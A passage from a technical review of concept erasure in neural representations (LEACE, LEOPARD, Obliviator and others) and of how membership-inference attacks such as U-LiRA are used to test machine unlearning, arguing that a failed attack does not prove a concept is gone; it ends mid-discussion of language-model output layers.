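They also work out how large the error on new data should be. The editor deletes an estimated direction, and the estimate is slightly off in every dimension. If the concept's signal was strong to begin with, the squared distance that remains between the class means is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples used for fitting. (The distance is in LEACE's whitened coordinates.)

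For two equally common groups, the constant of proportionality is about 4. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the squared distance is about 0.3, so the means are about 0.55 standard deviations apart along some direction. If the data follow bell curves, a probe using this direction would be right about 61% of the time. The editor cannot find this direction from their own sample, but an attacker with many more labelled examples could.

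LEACE equalises means only over the whole population, so a probe may still read the concept within a group, such as gender among nurses. He et al. prove that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable if the concept correlates with something a linear classifier should still be able to predict.

Their main example is a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can diagnose collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube. In their data, 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for healthy ones, with or without a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. The edit must therefore either destroy the score's diagnostic value or make average scores differ between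 patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis, for example by lowering every tube patient's score by 0.77. Among patients with a collapsed lung, a low score would then suggest a tube.

After LEACE, an attack on all the patients together did worse at detecting tubes than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so a common kind of audit would have passed the data as safe. But an attack could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes and found leakage within groups in all four image models they used.

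The *LEACE* paper's results on biographies may show the same effect. Before the edit, the rate at which a classifier recognised people's professions differed between men and women by 0.198 (root mean square over professions). LEACE reduced this gap to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited representations raised it to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. The refitted classifier may have picked up differences between men and women within each profession, which can remain even when the overall means are equal.

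### Other layers and other positions

Linear guardedness at one layer may not last until the next. Many networks apply ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. On the circle, suppose one ReLU unit receives x and another receives −x. For class 1, both output 0. For each of the other classes, one outputs 0.87 and the other outputs 0. The two outputs therefore sum to 0 for class 1 and 0.87 for the other classes, so a linear probe on this layer can identify class 1 perfectly.

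Concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, would delete the direction of this sum. However, each block of a language model performs several nonlinear steps between projections, and the concept may influence those steps. The *LEACE* paper also leaves open whether a network trained under scrubbing would learn to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear form.

An edit at one place also leaves copies of the concept elsewhere. A language model keeps a separate representation for each position in the text, and its attention mechanism passes information between positions. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) edited the representation at the last position of a prompt. They did this in the final layer because attention to the unedited positions partly undid any edit made in an earlier layer.

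This complicates experiments that edit a single layer and measure the change in output. The *LEACE* paper erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. Word prediction worsened only mildly when the erased layer came before layer 8, and most when it was layer 11. The paper concludes that part of speech has its causal effect mainly at layer 11. The same result could occur if later layers recompute part of speech from whatever an early edit leaves behind.

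In principle, a network could split a concept between two places so that neither alone reveals it. Let the concept be a fair coin toss, and let W be a second, independent toss. A representation that records only whether the two tosses match is statistically independent of the concept, so no probe of any kind can do better than guessing. Yet a later layer that also receives W can compute the concept exactly. He et al. use this construction to show that perfect erasure over a population does not prevent leakage once another variable is known.

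### What perfect erasure would cost

To defeat every probe at one place, an editor must make the edited representation statistically independent of the concept. This is easy if nothing else matters, since random numbers would do. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much other information can survive. Let X be the original representation, X′ the edited one and A the concept. If X′ is independent of A, then

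I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | A).

The left side is the number of bits of information the edited representation retains about the original. The right side is the average number of bits needed to specify the original once the concept is known. An edit that retains more than this must leak at least the excess about the concept.

For example, suppose a model has four equally likely representations, two for inputs with the concept and two for inputs without it. Specifying one takes two bits, one of which records whether the concept is present. The eraser can send the first member of each pair to one output and the second member of each pair to another. The output then contains one bit of information, the most the bound allows, and none of it is about the concept.

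This works because the two groups have matching probabilities. If one group split 50–50 and the other 90–10, the same map would produce one output more often in the second group, so the output would leak information about the group. An eraser can still make its output independent of the group by mapping some inputs at random, but it then falls short of the bound.

The results assume that there are finitely many possible representations. They also assume that the two groups never share one, so the representation always determines the concept. The eraser in the example relies on this second assumption because it has to identify which pair an input belongs to. With real data, researchers must estimate the groups' distributions from a limited sample.

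*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* compares several methods on synthetic data for which it can calculate the bound. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the concept. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, removed the concept but lost much of the other information, and the edited points collapsed into a small region. The paper's own eraser reached the bound when the groups' distributions matched. On real embeddings of words and texts, where the distributions had to be estimated, the paper's eraser leaked less than the other methods and kept about as much information as the nonlinear ones.

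### Erasers for nonlinear probes

Linear erasure can be extended by adding nonlinear functions of the representation as extra coordinates and then erasing linearly in the larger space. Kernel methods do this efficiently with very many functions. On the circle, we could add x² as a coordinate alongside x. The two groups have equal means in x and different means in x², so the eraser deletes x². But x is still there, and a nonlinear probe can square it again. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, make the general point that erasing linearly in a feature space protects only against probes that are linear in that same space.

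Other methods try to match the groups' entire distributions. LEOPARD, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), is still an orthogonal projection, but its directions are trained to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. With the kernel used in the paper, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The editor decides how many dimensions to keep. The table gives the paper's results for gender in BERT's representations of biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. The LEOPARD rows are for a version that applies LEACE first.

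| Edit | Dimensions kept (of 768) | Nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | not a projection | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | not a projection | 56.4% | 51.4% |

Linear guardedness for gender required deleting one direction. Bringing a nonlinear probe close to guessing required deleting more than 600, which lowered accuracy on profession by over 14 points. LEOPARD did worse than FaRM and KRaM on a dataset of tweets labelled by dialect as a stand-in for race. With only 15 dimensions left, the probe was still right 57.2% of the time after LEOPARD, compared with 53.7% after FaRM and KRaM and 50% for guessing. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear projections when a concept is encoded nonlinearly.

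Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. Each one learns to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between its output and the concept. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the representation and functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the representation and the label are independent. A second term rewards the network for keeping information about the original representation. After each round, another step rearranges the output so the next network can preserve useful information more easily.

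On BERT representations fine-tuned for three tasks, the best earlier methods left nonlinear probes 12 to 14 points above chance, while Obliviator brought them close to chance. Erasing race did more damage to predictions of sentiment when Akbari and colleagues skewed a sample of tweets so that one dialect dominated the happy tweets and the other dominated the sad ones. In the 39 language-model cases of Avitan and colleagues, Obliviator often did too much damage. By one of their counts, it kept the loss on a related concept, such as profession, to five points or less in only 13 cases.

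The paper's own method, MANCE, trains a neural-network probe and moves each representation to weaken the probe's prediction. It allows movement only along directions in which nearby, unedited representations vary, to avoid disturbing other concepts. Every eight rounds it trains a new probe, which can detect signals that the old one missed. Applied after LEACE and the covariance step, MANCE reduced the fresh probe's average lead to about zero. The loss on the related concept was at most three points in 37 of the 39 cases.

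This result is strong, but it covers only one kind of probe, because small neural networks were used both to guide the edit and to test it. Avitan and colleagues say that their measurements do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. They also reported results from the step of each run at which the probe came closest to chance on the test data. If someone had to decide in advance when to stop editing, a probe could probably recover somewhat more of the concept.

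### How the measured leak depends on the probe

Simai and colleagues offer a nonlinear method supported by a theorem. An encoder turns each representation into a code of 512 numbers. A decoder tries to reconstruct the representation from the code and the concept label, so the code doesn't need to contain the label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the code and the label.

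The theorem covers the ideal case in which the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept over the whole population. In that case, the code keeps all the information in the representation except the concept. The proof assumes that each representation is a one-to-one function of the concept and a remainder that is independent of it. Biographies violate this assumption because the remainder includes profession, which is correlated with gender. In a simulation, small violations did little harm.

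The theorem's protection against probes comes entirely from the assumption that the code is independent of the concept, which is what someone checking the edit would want to establish. The theorem does not show that training reaches the ideal case. It adds an assurance about the information that survives.

In practice the method did well. On BERT representations of biographies, it left probe accuracy at about 56% for gender and 74% for profession. At a similar accuracy for gender, Obliviator left profession at 56% or 61%, depending on whether it used profession labels. Simai and colleagues chose a five-layer neural network as their main probe because it was the strongest in their search. They then tested the edited representations with a four-layer neural network and a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel (RBF-SVM), which bases its decision on an input's similarity to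 selected training examples. They also used a nearest-neighbour probe, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples.

| Probe | Race in DIAL-MENTION | Race in DIAL-SENTIMENT | Gender in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer neural network | 52.9% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| RBF-SVM | 56.0% | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.3% | 62.4% | 56.8% |
| Always guess the most common answer | 50.1% | 63.1% | 53.7% |

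DIAL-MENTION and DIAL-SENTIMENT are sets of tweets, again with dialect as a proxy for race. On DIAL-MENTION, an auditor using only the neural network would report a leak of 2.8 points, and one using only nearest neighbours would report 7.2. On DIAL-SENTIMENT, the neural network detects more than nearest neighbours, which do worse than a constant guess. No kind of probe is the strongest on all three datasets, so one strong probe does not give an upper limit on the leak.

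Simai and colleagues also tested for independence without training a probe. They computed the HSIC between codes and labels on held-out data and compared it with the values from 500 random shuffles of the labels. They repeated this on 20 separate subsamples of DIAL-MENTION. The test rejected independence in none of the subsamples when each had 1,000 examples, in 4 when each had 2,000, and in 13 when each had 5,000. If the codes were independent of the labels, the test would reject independence in about one in 20 subsamples by chance at any size.

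The codes therefore still depend on race, but the smaller samples were not enough to show it. The nearest-neighbour probe was more sensitive here. On 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 57.3% would be more than four standard errors above the baseline.

Knowing how an edit works can help an attacker too. In another experiment, Simai and colleagues edited representations in the language model Qwen2.5-7B to make its output less toxic. One of the methods they compared, MiMiC, matches the mean and covariance of the toxic examples to those of the non-toxic ones. Fresh probes predicted toxicity from the edited representations with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as the 71.4% achieved using the prompt's topic alone. But MiMiC is invertible, like the soft projections described earlier. When the researchers applied its inverse and trained new probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited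 representations.

### Information beyond any feasible probe

Adding more kinds of probe makes a hidden signal harder to miss, but it can't prove that none remains. The *LEACE* paper points out that a representation could, in the worst case, contain the concept in encrypted form. With a good cipher, the encrypted label looks random to anybody without the key. Training a probe to read it would mean breaking the cipher, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, yet anybody with the key could read the label exactly.

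None of the experiments above found such a code in a trained network, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce one. But one could exist, so failed probes alone, however many, cannot prove that a representation contains no information about a concept.

The *LEACE* paper conjectures that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and that no efficient method can protect a concept against every nonlinear attacker without destroying other information. It allows an exception for data that come from a known process, because someone who knows how the concept entered the data may be able to remove that link directly, without first finding the concept in the representation.

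## How membership inference is used to test forgetting

A membership-inference attack can work from a model's outputs alone, whereas a probe needs access to its representations. To test forgetting, researchers run the attack on the examples whose influence the edit should have removed.

### A simple confidence attack

Kodge and colleagues tested their SVD edit with an attack of this kind that needs little compute. They recorded each model's confidence in the correct class on training images and unseen test images from the retained classes, then trained a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, to tell the two groups apart. Models tend to be more confident on their training images, so the SVM can learn to label high-confidence images as members and low-confidence images as non-members. The researchers then applied the SVM to the model's confidence on the forget class's training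 images and measured the share it labeled non-members.

The retrained reference scores 100% on this test. It was trained without any images labeled "automobile", so it gives that label a probability near zero for every picture, and the SVM treats such low confidence as a sign of non-membership. The SVM would also classify an automobile picture from the test set as a non-member. The score therefore depends on whether the model still predicts the class, and depends little on whether it has memorized particular pictures.

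The attack can also give erratic results. Kodge and colleagues compared their edit with SCRUB, which fine-tunes a model to depart from its original predictions on the forget examples and keep them on the retained ones. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB reduced a ResNet18's accuracy on the forget class to zero, as retraining does, but the SVM classified every forget-class image as a member, giving a score of 0%. Another method averaged 20% over ten forget classes from CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 42.16, which is what two scores of 100 and eight scores of 0 would give. This is probably because confidence barely separates the retained training images from the test images, so the SVM sometimes classifies every image the same way.

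Papers also score these attacks in opposite directions. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) surveys such tests. Some count how many forgotten examples the attack labels as non-members, so a high score is good. Others measure how often the attack can tell forgotten examples from unseen ones, so the ideal is 50%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports one score of each kind for the same edits, as do Kodge and colleagues. A score of 95% can therefore mean that an edit nearly matches retraining or that it fails badly.

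### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the adversary a training example or a fresh example from the same source. The adversary can query the model and must guess which kind of example it received. In the version for unlearning, the challenger first makes the model forget some of its training examples, then gives the adversary either one of those or an example the model never saw. Hayes and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the training and unlearning algorithms and can draw more data from the same source.

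The simplest strategy is the loss attack. A classifier's loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer, and the attack labels the example a member if the loss is below some threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right 60% of the time, but it was bad at identifying members. Only 48% of the images it ranked as most likely to be members, the 1% with the lowest loss, actually were. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, which it labeled non-members.

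The loss attack is weak because images differ in difficulty. A clear picture of a truck gets a low loss from almost any competent model, even one that never trained on it. To judge membership from a loss, the attacker needs to know what loss to expect on that picture with and without training on it.

### A separate comparison for each example

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates these expectations with shadow models. These are models that the attacker trains in the same way as the target, on random datasets that sometimes include the example and sometimes do not. The attacker records each shadow model's probability p for the correct answer and rescales it to

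φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)),

which gives values that roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models that trained on the example and another to those that did not. Dividing the height of the first curve by the height of the second, at the value observed in the target model, gives the likelihood ratio. A result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, states that no test is more powerful at a given rate of false alarms than one that sets a threshold on the true ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces the whole model to one number and assumes bell curves.

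After an edit, the attacker needs a different comparison. A forgotten example was in the training data, but the edit has since changed the model, so its outputs may resemble neither curve. Hayes and colleagues therefore adapted the attack into U-LiRA, which works as follows for a picture x:

1. Train many models on random datasets that include x.
2. Run the unlearning algorithm on each to make it forget x, and record φ for x.
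3. Train the same number of models without x, and record φ for x.
4. Fit a bell curve to each set of values.
5. Record φ for x in the model under test, and divide the height of the "unlearned" curve at that value by the height of the "retrained" curve.

The attack classifies x as trained on and then unlearned if the ratio is above 1, and as never trained on if the ratio is below 1.

For example, suppose the model under test gives the correct answer for a hard picture a probability of 0.88, so φ = log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.0. The unlearned shadow models have a mean φ of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the retrained ones have a mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. At φ = 2.0, the heights of the curves are 0.80 and 0.24, so the ratio is 3.3. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model unlearned the picture is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.24), or 77%.

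The same confidence can lead to the opposite verdict on an easier picture:

| Picture | Unlearned models: mean (standard deviation) | Retrained models: mean (standard deviation) | Ratio at φ = 2.0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2.0 (0.5) | 1.0 (1.0) | 3.3 | Unlearned |
| Easy | 3.5 (0.5) | 2.0 (0.5) | 0.011 | Never seen |

No single confidence threshold could produce both verdicts. Hayes and colleagues distinguish population attacks, which apply one rule to every example, from per-example attacks, which build a separate rule for each example. Kodge and colleagues' SVM is a population attack, and U-LiRA is a per-example one.

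If unlearning works perfectly, the two curves coincide for every example. The ratio is then always 1, and the attacker can only guess. When half the test examples are forgotten and half are unseen, guessing is right 50% of the time, so 50% is the ideal score.

The (ε, δ) definition of approximate unlearning given earlier also limits how accurate any attack can be. If δ is zero, no attack can be right more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1. Conversely, if an attack is reliably right 80% of the time, ε must be at least log 4, or about 1.4.

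Assuming that the values follow bell curves reduces the number of shadow models needed, but it can hide real differences. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned models' values form two separate clumps but have nearly the same overall mean and spread as the retrained models' values. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time in this case. When they instead estimated the curves' shapes from the data, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.

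### Measuring an attack

An attack usually produces a score for each example, and the attacker chooses how high the score must be to call the example a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly calls members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers summarise the results in several ways (in the unlearning game, forgotten examples count as the members):

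| Measure | Definition | Value for pure guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Share of correct verdicts on equal numbers of members and non-members | 50% |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member | 0.5 |
| Attack advantage | True-positive rate minus false-positive rate, at the threshold where the gap is largest | 0 |
| True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Share of members found when the attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members | 1% |

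If an attack at its best threshold flags 60% of members and 50% of non-members, its advantage is 10 percentage points and its balanced accuracy is 55%. In general, the best balanced accuracy is one half plus half the advantage.

Carlini and colleagues argue that averages hide the most serious privacy failures. They compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first exposes anybody. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack that was right 60% of the time found no members.

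### What a stronger attack finds after unlearning

Hayes and colleagues compared population and per-example attacks. They trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each unlearning algorithm, they made 40 copies of every classifier and had each copy forget a different random set of 200 images, all from the same class. Half of the resulting 10,240 unlearned models served as shadow models and half as targets. For every image in the class, U-LiRA had 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never seen it.

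For comparison, they used the population attack that did best in their tests. It trains a classifier on the target model's outputs for half of the forgotten and unseen images, then uses it to classify the other half. This gives it an advantage over U-LiRA, which learns only from shadow models.

Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two most successful algorithms, SCRUB and a method that pushes many weights toward zero, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's accuracy was two to three times as far above the 50% expected from guessing. If the population attack was right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would have been right 58% to 62% of the time. A researcher who ran only the population attack would have overestimated how well the two algorithms worked.

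The unlearning algorithms ranked in a similar order under both attacks. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) cites this as a reason to use attacks that need little compute when the aim is only to show that one method improves on another. That is reasonable, but a ranking does not measure how close the best method comes to retraining.

The averages also hide large differences between images. Every algorithm made some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. One cause is that unlearning can go too far. If a model's loss on an image is much higher than a retrained model's would be, the unusual loss reveals that the image was unlearned.

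This happened in a second experiment, on the language model PaLM 2. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 unusual ones: 100 random strings, 100 that revealed invented private information and 100 with false or hostile answers. They then applied unlearning to one of the three unusual groups. For the random strings, U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply after two passes of unlearning, when the two curves overlapped. With more passes, the curves separated again in the opposite order, and accuracy rose again. For the other two groups, accuracy never fell below about 80%.

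One unlearning procedure, designed to resist U-LiRA, stopped unlearning each string once its probability fell to the average for models that had never seen it. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of those the procedure had already stopped unlearning.

The CIFAR-10 classifiers were easy to attack. They had only 73% test accuracy, partly because Hayes and colleagues trained them without data augmentation (showing the model shifted or flipped copies of each image) to match earlier unlearning papers. Augmentation reduces overfitting, which narrows the gap between members and non-members that these attacks exploit. The size of U-LiRA's lead may therefore not carry over to better-trained models.

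Later papers, including *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026), still use U-LiRA as the standard strong attack. That paper uses 128 shadow models. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes a successor, RULI, which needs fewer shadow models because it focuses on selected examples. Selecting examples in the same way also made U-LiRA more accurate.

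### What unlearning reveals about the retained data

Making a model forget some examples can make others easier to identify as training data. Hayes and colleagues also ran their attack on images that stayed in the training data. The attack did better on nearly 70% of these images after unlearning with NegGrad+, which trains the model to do worse on the forget examples and better on the retained ones. The researchers suggest that further training on the retained data makes the model overfit to it.

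Retraining from scratch can have a similar effect. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, ran a population attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier before and after retraining it without the forget set. The share of retained images that the attack correctly labelled as members rose from 80.3% to 90.9%. This is a true-positive rate, so part of the rise could come from the attack labelling more images as members overall, including images the model was not trained on.

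Fu and colleagues then built an attack that compares the model's outputs before and after unlearning to classify examples as forgotten, retained or unseen. In one experiment it was right 95.6% of the time, even though the unlearning method was SISA, which retrains the affected parts of the model from scratch. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also uses both models' outputs, but to identify retained examples. An attacker who has both models can detect that an example's influence has disappeared, so the success of such an attack does not show that the unlearning failed. U-LiRA avoids this problem because it queries only the edited model and tests whether a retrained model would have given the same output.

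### Forgetting an example and forgetting a class

In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, each classifier had to unlearn 200 pictures of a class, while about 2,300 others of that class stayed in the training data. A reference model retrained without the 200 would therefore still recognise the class. This means the attack tests example-level membership, which is whether the model was trained on those particular pictures.

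When the forget set is an entire class, the retrained reference model has never seen that class, so the test is for whether the model being evaluated ever learned it. Researchers have adapted U-LiRA to this case by comparing how models that unlearned the class and models retrained without it respond to the class's images. The attack's ideal accuracy is still 50%, but the comparison now concerns the model's behavior on the class as a whole.

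A high score in the class-level test shows that the edited models are not equivalent to retrained ones, but not necessarily that they retain information about the class. Suppose the edited models give "automobile" a probability of about one in ten thousand on automobile pictures, and the retrained models give it about one in a hundred million. After rescaling, these are about −9 and −18, and if the values vary little within each group, U-LiRA can separate the two groups perfectly. Yet no model in either group would label the pictures "automobile", and the difference might have nothing to do with any information about automobiles left in the edited models.

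Class-level tests have also used far fewer shadow models. Kodge and colleagues trained eight pairs of unlearned and retrained models, using seven to estimate the distributions and the eighth to set the threshold. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* used three of each. The error in an estimated standard deviation is typically almost 30% with seven values and about 50% with three, compared with 6% with 128. Because U-LiRA depends on these estimates, a version with few shadow models may be much weaker than the attack Hayes and colleagues tested.

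### How well attacks work before any edit

An attack can detect forgetting only if it could identify the training examples beforehand, and on large models it often can't. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with up to about a billion parameters and ran LiRA on them. The AUC was always below 0.7 when the models made a single pass through a standard amount of training data for their size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest.

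Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so a shortage of shadow models does not explain these low scores. Repetition in training mattered much more. When a model with 44 million parameters trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

Some earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 for lower-compute attacks on language models. They treated text from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. An attack can succeed on such a test just because the newer text covers different subjects. In controlled comparisons, where both groups come from the same source, the lower-compute attacks often barely beat guessing.

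Image classifiers trained to reduce overfitting are also hard to attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) gave LiRA 256 shadow models, but standard methods for reducing overfitting in the target still weakened the attack considerably. Starting the target's training from a model already trained on other data weakened it further.

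They also point out that members are usually a small minority of the records an attacker might check. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 records are members, and an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag five members and nine non-members, so it will be wrong about most of the records it flags. This matters less in a test of forgetting, where the researcher chooses how many members and non-members to include.

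In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) edited a 675-million-parameter image generator trained on ImageNet so that requests for golden retrievers would produce Labradors. They then ran a loss attack, which tried to tell golden retriever images in the training data from ones in the validation set. The attack had almost nothing to detect even in the original model, where its AUC was 0.544 (chance is 0.5). The AUC stayed between 0.542 and 0.544 for five edited versions, even though the edits had changed what the model drew.

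The test used only 50 validation images of golden retrievers, so the 95% confidence interval for the original model was wide, from 0.42 to 0.66. The attack advantage was 12 to 14 percentage points, but with 50 images on each side, choosing the best threshold afterwards gives an advantage of about 12 points on average even if the two groups do not differ.

In another experiment, Mandal and Gottwald made a smaller generator of celebrity faces stop producing male faces. They ran the attack before and after the edits on a larger sample, with more than 8,000 male faces from the training set and more than 8,000 from outside it, but found no stronger signal. The AUC was 0.502 before the edits and between 0.501 and 0.509 after them. They conclude that their edits did not increase the risk from this attack. The results support that conclusion, but they are not evidence of forgetting, because the attack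 could not identify the training images even before the edits.

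## Why a failed attack does not show that the concept is gone

A failed attack shows that the concept is gone if the attack would have succeeded on an edited model that still contained it. This condition is often false, and sometimes it would be false even for a perfect attack. Kodge and colleagues assume it holds when they interpret their class-level version of U-LiRA. They take an accuracy near 50% to mean that the attack cannot tell the unlearned model from the retrained one, "implying perfect class unlearning".

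### Seen cats, unseen cats and dogs

A membership attack on cat pictures compares those the model trained on with those it did not, while a probe for the concept compares cat pictures with pictures of everything else. The result of one comparison therefore does not determine the result of the other.

Suppose a network represents each animal picture by two numbers: c, which is 1 for cats and −1 for other animals, and m, which is 1 for pictures the network trained on and 0 for the rest. Cats are equally common among the training pictures and the rest. If an editor deletes m, an attacker can only guess which pictures were in the training data, but a probe can still identify every cat. If the editor deletes c instead, no probe can find the cats, but the attacker can still identify every training picture.

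Real networks do not store memorised examples in a single coordinate, but something like the first case is common. A classifier that generalises well has about the same loss on cat images from its training set as on new ones, because it has learned what cats look like in general. The attack on Mandal and Gottwald's face generator, for instance, did no better than guessing while the generator was still producing male faces.

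*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) reports a similar result for an image classifier that consults a bank of stored examples and forgets an example when somebody deletes its key. With the bank switched off, the rest of the network still classified images better than chance, while membership attacks on the forgotten examples performed close to chance. The paper reasonably concludes that this part of the network kept no measurable membership signal for those examples, which is compatible with the network knowing the classes.

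The second case, in which membership is detectable but the concept is gone, is also plausible. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that the CIFAR-10 images easiest to identify as training data are mostly outliers, such as atypical or mislabelled pictures. A network may fit a mislabelled picture by memorising something peculiar to it, perhaps an odd background. Erasing the general concept would not necessarily erase that memorised detail, so an attack could succeed on a model that no longer holds the concept.

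This objection is weaker against the class-level test that Kodge and colleagues used, because its reference models were trained without any pictures of cats. But the test compares the models on only one number per picture, the rescaled confidence in the label "cat", so two models that agree on that number can still differ in other ways.

### An attack's success is only a lower bound

Suppose membership really is what we want to know about. The best possible advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) equals the total variation distance between what the attacker sees for members and what they see for non-members, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) uses this fact to limit every attack at once:

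advantage of any one attack ≤ total variation distance.

An attack with an advantage of 0.3 therefore proves that the distance is at least 0.3, but an advantage of zero gives no information about the distance, because the distance between any two distributions is at least zero.

For example, suppose every picture in a set has a loss of 2 under retrained models. After an edit, half of them have a loss of 1, because the edit did too little, and half have a loss of 3, because it did too much. An attack that ranks pictures by loss has an AUC of 0.5, since a forgotten picture is equally likely to have a higher or lower loss than an unseen one. But an attack that flags any loss far from 2 is always right, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value.

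*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* introduced a new attack for class forgetting and found that all the existing methods it examined were vulnerable, including methods that had done well on earlier tests. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the choice of attack can also change which method looks best, although the unlearning algorithms that Hayes and colleagues tested ranked similarly under weak and strong attacks.

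Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, make the one-sidedness explicit by converting attacks into lower bounds on ε, the parameter in the definition of approximate unlearning. In each run they divide the candidate forget data into batches, pick half of the batches at random, train on those and the retained data, and then unlearn the picked batches. An auditor who sees only the unlearned model guesses which batches the model was trained on. More correct guesses give a higher lower bound on ε.

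The method is good at refuting claims. It was tested on a CIFAR-100 classifier that unlearned by gradient ascent (training to do worse on the forget data), followed by fine-tuning on the retained data. A small ε means good unlearning, and the method showed that this classifier's ε was at least 79.5, which is very bad. For a language model trained on Shakespeare, the lower bound after the same kind of unlearning was only 0.17.

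A low bound from an audit is much harder to interpret. The researchers also audited an algorithm with a proven upper bound on ε, which they set as high as 100,000. An ε that large permits an attack that is right essentially every time, so the proof guarantees practically no privacy. The audit's lower bound was still about zero, so the true ε could have been anywhere from 0 to 100,000.

Part of the reason is that this audit could not have produced a large bound on ε. It used six batches and 100 runs, and there are only 20 ways to pick three batches out of six. Under the paper's formula, an auditor who guessed all six correctly in every run would have obtained a bound of about 3.2. The result near zero shows that this auditor barely beat guessing, but even a perfect auditor could not have distinguished an ε of 4 from an ε of 100,000.

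Sarmasarkar and colleagues studied mathematically simpler problems to see how much of the gap came from weak auditing. The gap was much smaller on these problems but still large. For a linear regression with a proven ε of 100, their better auditor gave a lower bound of 2.3.

### A direction the output layer ignores

Even an attack that made the best possible use of a model's outputs would miss anything that does not affect them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem about this for language models.

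A language model turns its context C (the prompt and the words so far) into a final representation R. The output layer computes WR + b, which gives every word a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

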